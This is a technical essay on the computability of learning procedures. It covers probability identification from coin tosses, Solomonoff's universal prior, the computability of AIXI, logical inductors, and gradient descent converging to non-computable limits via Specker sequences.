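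A real number is computable if a program can approximate it to any requested accuracy. Ω is not computable, so if the coin's probability of heads is Ω, a learner that only divides the number of heads by the number of tosses converges to a non-computable number. Convergence is slow, because the typical error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of tosses. Each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses, so ten digits take about a million.

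A stricter aim, the counterpart of EX, is to settle on a program for p, which requires p to be computable. Vitányi and Chater prove that a learner can do this with probability 1 if a program can list a collection of computable distributions that includes p.

For coins, one method is to toss n times and return the first number on the list that is within n^(−1/3) of the fraction of heads. This margin shrinks more slowly than the random fluctuations, so the true value eventually stays within it. Every earlier number on the list eventually falls outside. If the list begins 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and the true value is 3/4, the last earlier number to fall outside is 2/3. After 10,000 tosses the margin is about 0.046, which is less than the 0.083 between 2/3 and 3/4.

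Random sampling also changes Gold's negative result about learning from positive examples. That result depends on misleading presentations, such as listing the set {2, 4, 9} by giving 4 and 9 once each and then repeating 2 forever. If examples come from a fixed distribution, such a run has probability zero, and a number's absence is evidence that it is not in the set. Vitányi and Chater (2017) argue in *Identification of Probabilities* that a child could therefore in principle learn the exceptions in a grammar from correct sentences alone.

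They defend the restriction to computable distributions partly by arguing that a brain can represent nothing else, so anything uncomputable in the world would be trivially unlearnable. That is right if learning means settling on an exact description, but a learner can still get arbitrarily close to a distribution that none of its hypotheses represents, as the coin with probability Ω shows.

### Why no learner handles every computable coin

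Vitányi and Chater claimed in an early version of their paper that one algorithm could identify every computable p. Laurent Bienvenu, Benoit Monin and Alexander Shen proved that none can, and Vitányi and Chater corrected the claim.

A simple version of the proof resembles Gold's construction. Suppose that a computable learner settles, with probability 1, on a correct program for every computable p. If p = 1/2, then after enough tosses, say a thousand, the learner has a 90% chance of returning a program for 1/2. A thousand tosses hardly distinguish this coin from one with p = 0.5001, so the learner is also about 90% likely to return a program for 1/2 when p = 0.5001, which is wrong.

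The learner must also succeed on 0.5001, so at some later stage it has a 90% chance of returning a program for that number. We then move p again, by an amount too small to make the earlier answer right or to change the chance of getting it much. Repeating this forever produces a sequence that converges to a number p. For this p, there are infinitely many stages at which the learner has a more than 80% chance of being wrong, so with probability at least 80% it is wrong infinitely often.

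The limit p is computable because a program can carry out the search without having to decide whether any returned program is correct. It tries later stages and nearby values of p until it finds a pair for which the returned programs, run for long enough, are visibly wrong with high probability.

Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, prove the much stronger result that no algorithm can succeed with even a small fixed probability, such as 1%, on every computable coin. Letting the learner keep changing its hypothesis doesn't help either, as long as each hypothesis must meet a fixed standard for how well it explains the data.

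One can measure how good an explanation is by comparing two lengths. If a distribution gives a string the probability 2⁻ᵐ, describing the string should take about m bits. If a much shorter description exists, the string looks atypical of the distribution. For example, a thousand heads in a row has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under a fair coin, but a few dozen bits, plus a constant, are enough to describe it. The difference between m and the length of the shortest description is the string's deficiency, and an infinite sequence is typical of a distribution if the deficiencies of its beginnings stay below some bound. A sequence can be typical of many distributions. If a machine first tosses a coin to decide whether to print only 0s or to imitate another machine, every sequence typical of the other machine's distribution is also typical of this one's.

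Bienvenu and colleagues found that learning becomes possible without the fixed bound, although they had expected otherwise. A single computable learner works for every computable distribution, including those in which each outcome depends on earlier ones. From some stage on, the data are typical of every distribution the learner returns, but it may keep changing its answer forever, and the distributions' deficiencies may grow without limit.

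The construction begins with a learner that has a halting oracle and settles on the distribution that minimizes the sum of the distribution's description length and the data's deficiency under it. The computable learner replaces the oracle with converging guesses and blends the guessed distributions into one that gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the oracle learner's distribution. This adds at most a fixed amount to the deficiency, so the data remain typical. The idea comes from Harrington's learner, whose programs may make finitely many errors.

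Barmpalias and Stephan (2017), in *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit*, showed that the oracles that let a learner settle on a single distribution in every computable case are exactly the high oracles, the same ones Adleman and Blum had found for learning all computable functions. With a high oracle, a learner can eventually recognise which programs on the list define a distribution everywhere, and ignore the rest. Conversely, Barmpalias and Stephan use any successful learner to compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function, by running the hypotheses it might return on longer and longer data and recording how long they take.

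Without an oracle, a computable learner can still provably meet a weaker criterion, which is to return the index of one correct distribution infinitely often and every other index only finitely often. This singles out a correct answer over the whole infinite run, but the learner may keep returning wrong ones in between, so its latest hypothesis may be wrong at any given stage.

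## Solomonoff induction and logical induction: learners whose ideal beliefs are not computable

When the data barely distinguish several candidate distributions, a learner has trouble settling on one. It can still predict the next observation by averaging the predictions of all the candidates, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a learner in 1964, with candidates that include every computable source of data. Its predictions are well defined, but no program can compute them.

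### Averaging over hypotheses

Suppose the data are bits that arrive one at a time, and the learner states a probability for each bit before seeing it. A probability measure μ assigns each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the data begin with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), because either a 0 or a 1 must follow x.

Given measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … and positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … that add up to 1, the mixture is ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …, and it assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to a 1 following x.

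For example, let the hypotheses be "always 1" with weight 1/2, "alternating bits, starting with 1" with weight 1/4, and a fair coin with weight 1/4. The mixture gives the first bit a 7/8 chance of being 1. After two 1s, the alternating hypothesis is ruled out and the chance of another 1 is 17/18. After ten 1s, it is 4097/4098.

No term of the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i. This property, called domination, limits how much worse the mixture can do than any of its members. Let the loss on a bit be −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave it, so a 50:50 prediction loses 1 bit and a correct, certain one loses nothing. The total loss on x is −log₂ ξ(x) for the mixture and −log₂ μᵢ(x) for the member μᵢ. By domination, the mixture loses at most −log₂ wᵢ bits more than μᵢ, whatever the length or source of the data. For a member with weight 1/1024, this limit is 10 bits.

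If one hypothesis of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ predicts the data perfectly, the mixture's total loss never exceeds 100 bits. It can therefore give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, but this bound does not determine when the last time will be.

*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives a similar bound for random data. If a hypothesis of weight w generates the data, the expected squared distances between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities add up to at most ln(1/w), or about 69 for a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. For a learner that uses only the currently most probable hypothesis, the bound is 21/w, which is exponentially larger, and in some cases the errors are that large.

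There are countably many computable measures, so some list contains them all, and the measures on it can be combined into a mixture. The mixture's predictions converge to the right probabilities whichever computable source generates the data. However, no program can generate the list.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Two years before his paper on trial and error, Putnam criticized the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal method of inductive inference. Putnam thought such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. He proved that no method can meet both conditions. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reduces the proof to a few lines.

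A predictor converges on a sequence if its probability for the correct next bit approaches 1. No computable predictor converges on every computable sequence, because we can use the predictor to write a program that generates a sequence on which it fails to converge. At each step, the program calculates the predictor's probability of a 1 to within 0.1. If the result is at most 0.5, the program outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 0.6. Its log loss is therefore at least 0.73 bits at every step, while a predictor that runs the program has no loss.

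After n bits, k of them 1s, Laplace's rule gives the next bit a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of being 1. We can build a sequence against this rule by making the next bit 1 when that chance is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The chance starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. It returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and Laplace's rule never learns the pattern.

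Gold's proof that no computable learner identifies every computable function requires waiting for the learner to change its program. The proof for predictors needs no waiting, because a predictor must output a number at every step. It also applies to predictors that use no hypotheses, a point Legg and colleagues stress about their own negative results.

The mixture of all computable measures is not computable, but a machine with a halting oracle can compute one version of it. This version only needs to include measures whose predictions are all fractions, since every other computable measure lies below a constant multiple of one of these. For each program, the machine goes through the finite strings in order and asks the oracle whether the program halts on each. If the program halts and outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, the machine uses that as the prediction. At the first string where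 this fails, the machine switches to the predictions of a fair coin for that string and all later ones. The resulting list contains only computable measures, including all those whose predictions are fractions.

The machine can then calculate ξ(x) to any accuracy by adding enough terms. As in Shoenfield's limit lemma, a program without the oracle can replace the oracle's answers with guesses, and its approximations converge to ξ(x). This makes ξ limit-computable, which for a real-valued function means that one program generates approximations that converge to each value, though they may never stop changing.

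### Solomonoff and Levin's universal prior

In a 1964 paper, Solomonoff presented this mixture along with several other proposals, and remarked that the mixture is not computable. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, gave the best known of these proposals a rigorous form.

Levin enlarged the class of hypotheses to include sources of data that may stop producing output. A program can list all computable sources only if its list also includes sources that may stop, just as it can list all programs but not exactly those that halt on every input.

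The universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when the machine reads coin tosses as its program and prints bits that it can never erase. If the machine has read exactly 8 tosses when it completes x, that sequence of tosses contributes 1/256 to M(x).

A program that prints 101 and then nothing more contributes to M(101) but to neither M(1010) nor M(1011). So M(x0) + M(x1) can be smaller than M(x), which makes M a semimeasure rather than a measure.

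To approximate M(x), we run all programs in parallel and add 2⁻ℓ to a total whenever a program of length ℓ finishes printing x. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). At any stage it is a lower bound for M(x), but we cannot tell how far below M(x) it is, just as we cannot tell which programs will still halt.

A program can list all the semimeasures that one can approximate from below in this way. M is one of them and dominates all the others, so the enlarged class contains a universal member, unlike the class of computable measures.

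M is still not computable, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove with Putnam's construction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If M were computable, we could compute a sequence in which M gives each bit a probability of at most 0.6 given the earlier bits. The probability M assigns to the first t bits would then shrink to 0 as t grows. But M dominates the measure that gives this computable sequence probability 1, so that probability cannot fall below some positive constant.

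M's predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), and while the estimates of both numbers can only rise, their ratio can go either way:

| Stage | Estimate of M(x) | Estimate of M(x1) | Estimated chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Later | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Later still | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The ratio converges, so the predictions are limit-computable, but the estimates need not approach their limit from below. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the program's lower bound on M's probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, then writing a 0, and repeating. Each run of 1s must end, because M's probability of another 1 would converge to 1 if the run continued forever. The resulting sequence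 is computable, yet M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which contradicts M's convergence on every computable sequence.

Putnam's argument does not apply directly to M, because no program can compute M's predictions and then choose bits that go against them. A machine with a halting oracle can do this, producing a limit-computable sequence in which M never gives the next bit a probability above 0.6. Sterkenburg points out that moving to a larger class of predictors does not help, because a predictor that is universal for all limit-computable predictors would, for the same reason, not be limit-computable itself. The same problem recurs at every higher level.

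### More computing time and more data

Two limits are involved here. In one, the data stay fixed and computing time grows. For example, after the first hundred values of the squares function, the estimates of M's next prediction change as more programs finish and converge to M's actual prediction. No program computes the function that gives M's prediction for every string of data.

In the other, the data grow and each prediction uses the exact value of M. If a computable source generates the data, then with probability 1 M's predictions converge to the source's probabilities. On the squares function, M's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1. So M's predictions converge to a computable law even though M itself is not computable.

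A real learner has to increase its data and its computing time together, so it must decide how long to compute after each new bit. If a program makes that decision, the learner is computable and, by Putnam's argument, fails on some computable sequence. If no program can make it, nobody can run the learner. Sterkenburg concludes that any approximation of M gives up what made M attractive, its ability to learn every computable sequence.

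This also weakens a common reply to the objection that M depends on the choice of universal machine. Defenders answer that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate, because all versions of M converge to the same correct probabilities. Sterkenburg credits the philosopher Sven Neth with observing that computable approximations lose this guarantee, so two of them may disagree forever on data from a computable source. Defenders therefore cannot use approximations to answer the objection that M is not computable and also rely on convergence to answer the objection about the universal machine.

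How much a computable version of Solomonoff induction can learn depends on the time limits it allows. In *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, Zimmermann and Cremers take these limits from mathematical proofs. Their learner lists the consequences of a fixed system of axioms. After n bits, it collects the functions that the first n consequences show to be defined on every input, and sets the time limit to the largest value any of them takes at n. It suspends any program that has not printed n bits within that limit, and restores the program with a lower weight if it catches up.

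The learner succeeds on a sequence if some function bounds the running time of a program for it and the axioms prove that this function is defined everywhere. With a weak axiom system, the learner misses a sequence whose programs all need time that grows like the Ackermann function, which outgrows every function that simple nested loops can compute. With the usual axioms for whole-number arithmetic, it learns that sequence but misses others. Stronger axioms let it learn more sequences, but by Putnam's argument no choice of axioms lets it learn every computable sequence.

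### Versions that are not even limit-computable

Leike and Hutter classified several versions of M by how hard they are to approximate, and in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) they did the same for an agent that acts on such predictions. They argue that an ideal learner should at least be limit-computable, because an ordinary machine cannot approximate an ideal that is not, and such an ideal could not guide practical research.

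| Object | Limit-computable? |
|---|---|
| M(x) | Yes, from below |
| M's predictions | Yes, but the estimates can rise and fall |
| M rescaled so that no probability is lost | Yes, but the estimates can rise and fall |
| M without the programs that print only finitely many bits | No, for some universal machines |
| AIXI as Hutter defined it, with an infinite future | No |
| A nearly optimal AIXI with a revised definition of value | Yes |

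Removing the programs that eventually stop printing requires knowing which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which deciding this is as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input. When the machine is given n + 1 ones followed by a 0, it prints those bits, then runs program n on one input after another and prints another 0 each time program n halts. The output is therefore infinite exactly when program n halts on every input.

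For every other program, the machine has an equally long one that prints the same output with 0s and 1s swapped. These programs therefore contribute equally to a string and its swapped version. For n = 3, the repaired probabilities of 11110 and 00001 differ by 1/32 if program 3 halts on every input, and are equal otherwise. If the repaired M were limit-computable, a guessing procedure could decide whether any given program halts on every input, which is impossible by the argument about E(q).

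The mixture that uses a halting oracle avoids this problem because it never discards a program. When a program fails, the mixture replaces its predictions with those of a fair coin from then on, so computing the mixture doesn't require determining whether a program works on every string.

AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a mixture like M over all environments and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Ties are one obstacle to approximating it. If two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates of their values may converge but keep switching which action is ahead, so that the choice between them never converges.

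If the agent knew that two actions were tied, it could choose either, but ties are hard to detect. This problem disappears if we accept any action whose value is within ε of the best. The agent can then keep its current choice until another action's estimate is better by more than ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each switch raises the true value by at least, say, ε/4, so the agent switches only finitely many times.

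The other obstacle is that Hutter's original definition of an action's value counts only environments that continue forever, which raises the same question as the repaired M. Under this definition, even a nearly optimal agent is not limit-computable. Under Leike and Hutter's replacement, which works backwards from later values to earlier ones, the nearly optimal agent is limit-computable. Ties remain a problem even when the agent knows its environment and that environment is computable. A program can then find nearly optimal actions, but Leike and Hutter show only that the exactly optimal ones are limit-computable. Similarly, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), nearly optimal agents that seek information instead of reward are limit-computable if they have a finite horizon, while the best known bound for exactly optimal ones is one level higher.

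### When the world is not computable

M's convergence depends on the data coming from a computable source. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature does not share the computability restrictions of statisticians. Defenders of Solomonoff induction can reply that even if nature is not computable, our methods of prediction are, and M predicts nearly as well as any of them on any data.

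This follows from domination, which holds for every string and makes no assumption about the source. If a forecasting program is 10,000 bits long, M's total loss exceeds the program's by at most about 10,000 bits. Over a million predictions, that averages at most about 0.01 bits per prediction. On this view, M's hypotheses are ways of predicting, and none of them has to describe how the world works.

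M can predict the values of the halting function well, even though no program computes them all. As the section on finite descriptions explained, about 40 bits, plus a constant, determine the first million values. A program for M must also mark where each number ends, which brings its length to about 50 bits plus a constant. M's total loss on the million values is at most about that length, compared with a million bits for a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome.

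The digits of Chaitin's number Ω, by contrast, pass every computable test of randomness, and M's total loss on them stays within a constant of the loss from predicting 50:50 every time. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate M's predictions to any accuracy, but it can predict these digits better by computing them directly.

Suppose that every digit of Ω appears twice in a row. A simple program predicts the second copy from the first and loses 1 bit per pair, so M also loses at most about 1 bit per pair. This bound covers only the total loss, so it does not guarantee that M becomes certain about the second copies. Leike and Hutter use a theorem that for some sequences in which every bit appears twice, M's probability for the second copy does not converge to 1. M must then offset its losses on the second copies by predicting some of the first copies better than a coin would.

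Sterkenburg compares the defence with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction. Reichenbach accepted that induction might fail, and argued that it succeeds whenever any method can. Sterkenburg's main objection is that the defence considers only computable rivals to M, on the grounds that we can use no others, even though M itself is not computable. If we also allow limit-computable methods, so that M is included, M is no longer the best, since some of these methods perfectly predict a sequence on which M always fails.

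That objection seems right about M as a method, but M's loss can still serve as a benchmark because the guarantee holds whether or not anyone can calculate the numbers involved.

### Logical induction

A mixture learner revises its beliefs when new data arrive. But a learner can also be uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows, such as a distant digit of π or whether a program halts. Probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires every true mathematical statement to be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2.

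*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day. The program receives the theorems of an axiom system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, as another program proves them. Its beliefs on each day are a finite table of sentences and probabilities. Below, we assume the axioms are consistent.

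The probabilities act as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone can buy or sell shares at the day's price. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents. A trader who buys a share each day risks a limited amount before the sentence is proved, and then gains 50 cents a day forever. This trader exploits the market, meaning that its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are bounded. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader whose daily calculations take polynomial time can exploit it.

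To construct a logical inductor, the program lists these traders, which is possible because each can have an explicit time limit. On day n it combines the first n traders into one, capping each trader's losses. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount.

Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would then profit at every price. So the definition requires each order to change continuously with the price, which means that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

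Putnam's argument does not rule out this construction, because the competitors all have the same kind of time limit and the market can exceed it. Papazov and Flammarion's learners for polynomial-time functions rely on the same advantage.

### Why the limiting beliefs are not computable

The price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high, never hold more than one share, and gain at least 20 cents each time. The full proof makes this trader's orders continuous.

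The limiting price of a provable sentence is $1. If it were 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain about 10 cents a day. Similarly, the limiting price of a refutable sentence, one whose negation is provable, is $0. These two facts imply that the limit is not computable.

Suppose a program could approximate every limiting price to within 0.1. Then a program S could output yes for a sentence if the approximation exceeds 0.5, and no otherwise. S would output yes for every provable sentence and no for every refutable one. It could output either answer for sentences that are neither.

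For each number i, let A(i) be the sentence "program i, run on input i, stops and returns 0". Let Q be the program that takes i, runs S on A(i), and returns 1 if S outputs yes and 0 if S outputs no. Q always stops, and we call its index q. If S outputs yes on A(q), then Q returns 1 on input q. Tracing the computation gives a proof of this from the axioms, so A(q) is refutable and S should have output no. If S outputs no, then Q returns 0 on input q, so A(q) is provable and S should have output yes. S therefore cannot exist, and the limiting prices are not computable.

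The argument applies to any procedure whose limiting beliefs are 1 for provable sentences and 0 for refutable ones. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a much cruder such procedure, which assigns every sentence 0 and changes it to 1 when it finds a proof. A logical inductor also forms good beliefs before proofs are found. If a program always returns 0, 1 or 2 but takes ever longer to do so, a logical inductor learns to expect one of these values for each new output long before anyone could calculate it. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, it gives each possible digit a probability close to 10%.

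The limit is limit-computable, since a single program generates all the prices. However, no program can approximate it from below. The limiting probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a lower bound for one gives an upper bound for the other, and approximating both from below would make the limit computable. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an earlier method for assigning probabilities to sentences, proposed by Hutter and others in 2013, has no computable approximation at all.

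The convergence also has no computable rate, even for provable sentences. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any accuracy, a day from which the price must be that close to $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether a sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price is too low for a provable sentence.

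If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If not, the second succeeds, because the sentence's limiting price is strictly below $1. Otherwise a trader could profit from the overconfidence. With a single dollar, it could buy one share of the sentence's negation when the negation's price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. If that price went to 0, the trader would collect infinitely many shares, each of which might still pay $1. Since no program can decide provability, the rate of convergence is not computable. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, in part because it converges so slowly.

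### A universal predictor inside the market

Logical inductors can also predict ordinary data. If we add to the language new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that do not appear in the axioms, and read bₙ as "the nth bit is 1", the limiting prices give a probability to every finite string. These probabilities dominate M, so the limiting prices also learn to predict every computable sequence. This is what Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) mean when they say, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that logical inductors perform universal induction given enough time to think.

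Although the limiting prices dominate M, M does not dominate them. The limiting prices give positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of the axioms of arithmetic, meaning ways of declaring every sentence true or false without contradiction. If M dominated the limiting prices, it would also give this set positive probability. A program that tosses coins could then print such an extension with positive probability, which is impossible.

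Each day's prices are computable, so Putnam's argument applies to them. Suppose we predict bit n+1 from the prices of day n, conditional on the first n bits. These predictions converge on every sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time. But they fail to converge on some computable sequence that takes longer to generate, although predictions from the limiting prices do converge on it.

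## Gradient descent and other procedures on real-valued parameters

The weights of a neural network, like a logical inductor's limiting prices, are real numbers. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, adjusts the weights by smaller and smaller amounts. A real-valued parameter can therefore converge without ever reaching its limit, as 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on converge to 1/3. In the halting table, by contrast, the guess about each program eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

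### Computable real numbers

A real number is computable if a program can approximate it to any requested accuracy. √2 and π are both computable. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) traces the definition to Émile Borel. Around 1912, he called a number computable if one could obtain a fraction within 1/n of it for every positive whole number n, but he had no exact notion of a program.

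Turing's 1936 definition of a computable number required a program that prints its digits. A definition based on approximations covers the same numbers, and Turing switched to it in a correction published in 1937. As Avigad and Brattka explain, no program can turn every approximating program into one that prints digits. For example, suppose a program keeps returning 1/2 as its approximations become more accurate. A later approximation may still fall slightly to either side, so the first binary digit could be 1, if the number is above 1/2, or 0, if it is below.

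A sequence converges effectively if its nth term is within 2⁻ⁿ of the limit. Any sequence with a computable rate of convergence meets this standard if we skip enough terms along the way. If a program generates fractions that converge effectively, their limit is computable by definition.

A computable sequence can converge to a non-computable number, even if it only moves in one direction. According to *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (Brattka, 2016), Turing observed this without proof, and Ernst Specker published a proof in 1949. Mathematicians call such sequences Specker sequences.

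To build a decreasing sequence, let ξₙ be 1 minus the sum of 1/2ⁱ over all programs i, from 1 to n, that stop within n steps. These fractions never increase and never fall below 0, so they converge to some number ξ. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, ξ is the sum of 1/2ⁱ over the programs that run forever. Its ith binary digit is 1 if program i runs forever and 0 if it stops.

If a program could approximate ξ to any accuracy, we could find out whether program i stops by waiting for a stage n ≥ i at which ξₙ is less than 1/2ⁱ above ξ. If program i has not stopped by then, it never will, because stopping would lower the later terms by 1/2ⁱ, to below ξ. This would compute the halting function, which no program can do, so ξ is not computable.

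### Gradient descent towards a non-computable number

Gradient descent starts from some parameter value x and repeatedly subtracts the slope of a loss function at x, multiplied by a fixed step size. We can use the Specker sequence to define a loss:

f(x) = 1/2 · max(0, x − ξ₁)² + 1/4 · max(0, x − ξ₂)² + 1/8 · max(0, x − ξ₃)² + …

The function f is an average loss over examples that a program can generate. Example n has probability 1/2ⁿ, and its loss is (x − ξₙ)² if x > ξₙ and 0 otherwise. For x between 0 and 1, the sum of the first N terms is within 1/2ᴺ of f(x), so f is computable. Every term is convex (its graph never bends downwards), so f is convex too.

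The slope of f at x is 2s(x), where s(x) is the sum of max(0, x − ξₙ)/2ⁿ over all n ≥ 1. With step size 1/2, gradient descent replaces x by x − s(x). The weights 1/2ⁿ add up to 1, so the new value is a weighted average of the numbers min(x, ξₙ).

Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 1. Infinitely many programs stop, so every ξₙ is greater than ξ, and the average is always greater than ξ too. The parameter therefore decreases at every step but never reaches ξ, so it has a limit. The slope must be 0 at the limit and is positive at every point above ξ, so the limit is ξ. One program can approximate the parameter at every step to any accuracy, but the limit is not computable.

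The loss converges to 0 at a known rate. Gradient descent subtracts s(x) from x at each step, and s(x) falls as x falls, so the amounts subtracted never grow. They add up to less than 1, so after k steps the next one is below 1/(k + 1). Squaring a number between 0 and 1 cannot increase it, so f(x) is at most s(x), and the loss after k steps is also below 1/(k + 1). No program can compute a similar bound on the distance between x and ξ, since that would make ξ computable.

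Suppose that programs A, B and C from the halting table are the first three on the list and that no others ever halt. Then ξₙ is 1 at first, 1/2 from n = 3, 1/4 from n = 12 and 1/8 from n = 200.

| Step | Parameter x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.528 | 0.00023 |
| 25 | 0.4999 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 0.252 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.250 | 2 × 10⁻⁶² |
| Limit | 0.125 | 0 |

After a million steps, x is still twice its limit, although the loss is almost zero. Only examples 200 and later still push x down, and their combined probability is 2⁻¹⁹⁹. Gradient descent needs about 6 × 10⁵⁹ more steps to cover half the remaining distance. With the full list of programs, there are infinitely many such delays, and no computable function bounds them all.

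*Moduli of regularity and rates of convergence for Fejér monotone sequences* (2017) contains a near mirror image of this example, in which the parameter rises from 0 towards the limit of an increasing Specker sequence.

Some weaker guarantees are still computable. In the decreasing example, x falls by less than 1 in total, so if we divide the first 100,000 steps into 100 stretches of 1,000, x must move by less than 0.01 during at least one of them. Logicians call such a bound a rate of metastability. It limits how long we may have to wait for x to stay nearly still for a given number of steps, but it doesn't rule out larger moves afterwards.

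The function f has computable minimisers. Every x up to ξ has zero loss, so 0 is a minimiser, and gradient descent that starts at 0 stays there. The update from x to x − s(x) is nonexpansive, which means it never moves two points further apart. Neumann (2015), in *Computational Problems in Metric Fixed Point Theory and their Weihrauch Degrees*, proved that in finitely many dimensions, a computable nonexpansive map from a bounded convex region to itself always leaves some computable point fixed. But finding rates of convergence for the usual iterative methods is as hard as taking limits, even on the interval from 0 to 1. In infinitely many dimensions, there may be no computable fixed point. *Quantitative results on Fejer monotone sequences* (2014) adds that even when a computable fixed point exists, the usual methods generally do not converge to one.

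### From the parameter to a function

A non-computable parameter does not always give a non-computable function. If a network multiplies its input by a non-computable number ξ and then by 1/ξ, it returns the input unchanged. Similarly, we can multiply the incoming weights and bias of any hidden ReLU neuron by a positive ξ and divide its outgoing weights by ξ without changing the network's output.

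In other cases, we can recover the parameter from the function. Consider a classifier that labels a fraction q with 1 if q is greater than the parameter, and with 0 otherwise. When the parameter is ξ, no program computes these labels. If one did, we could use it to label 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on, and approximate ξ to any accuracy.

During training, the classifier uses the current x instead of ξ. If q is at most ξ, the label is always 0, because x stays above ξ. If q is greater than ξ, the label changes from 0 to 1 when x falls below q and never changes back. The classifiers therefore converge pointwise to a non-computable function, and the label for each input changes at most once. A program can make the comparisons if it first replaces x at step k with a fraction that is larger by at most 1/2ᵏ, although the label may then change more than once. If the inputs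 are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the classifier's error rate is x − ξ, which goes to zero at no computable rate.

The classifier accepts only fractions because no program can compute it on all real inputs, even when the threshold is 1/2. A program receives a real number as a series of approximations, and if these are all 1/2, the program can never determine whether the number is slightly larger. More generally, every computable function of real numbers is continuous, as Borel observed.

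The example also depends on infinitely many training points. If we train on only the first N, keeping their weights, gradient descent converges to ξ_N, which is a rational number.

### What makes the limit computable

Gradient descent on a convex loss has a computable limit exactly when it has a computable rate of convergence. If the step size is small enough, as it is here, gradient descent never moves farther from any minimiser. So if the limit is computable, a program can run until x is guaranteed to be within 0.01 of it, and x will stay that close. The equivalence can fail for sequences that can move away from their limit. *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities* (2022) gives a computable sequence of fractions that converges to 0 with no computable rate.

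A unique minimiser is enough to make the limit computable. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (Boche, Pohl and Poor, 2025) states two standard facts about a computable function on a bounded region with computable corners. Its minimum value is always computable, and if only one point attains that value, the point is computable too.

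A program can locate a unique minimiser on an interval by cutting the interval into short pieces and approximating the minimum on each piece more and more accurately. It discards a piece once another piece is certain to have a lower minimum. Eventually only the piece that contains the minimiser is left, or two neighbouring pieces if the minimiser lies on their border. If the loss is also convex, gradient descent has a computable rate of convergence. For example, to get within 0.01 of the minimiser, the program can calculate how far above its minimum the loss must be at any point farther away, then run gradient descent until the guaranteed bound on the excess loss is below that amount.

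A convex function on an interval always has a computable minimiser. If it has only one minimiser, that minimiser is computable. If it has several, every point between them is also a minimiser, and some of those points are fractions and therefore computable. But the proof does not show which case holds, and gradient descent may converge to a different minimiser.

Without convexity, a computable loss may have no computable minimiser. Brattka credits Daniel Lacombe (1957) and Specker (1959) with a computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 that attains its maximum only at non-computable points. Its negative is a loss for which any procedure that converges to a global minimiser has a non-computable limit. Such a loss must have infinitely many global minimisers, because an isolated one would be the only minimiser on some small interval, and therefore computable.

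Replacing a non-convex loss with the largest convex function below it does not always help. According to *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), Holger Boche has shown that this convex function can be non-computable even when the loss is piecewise linear and has a single lowest point.

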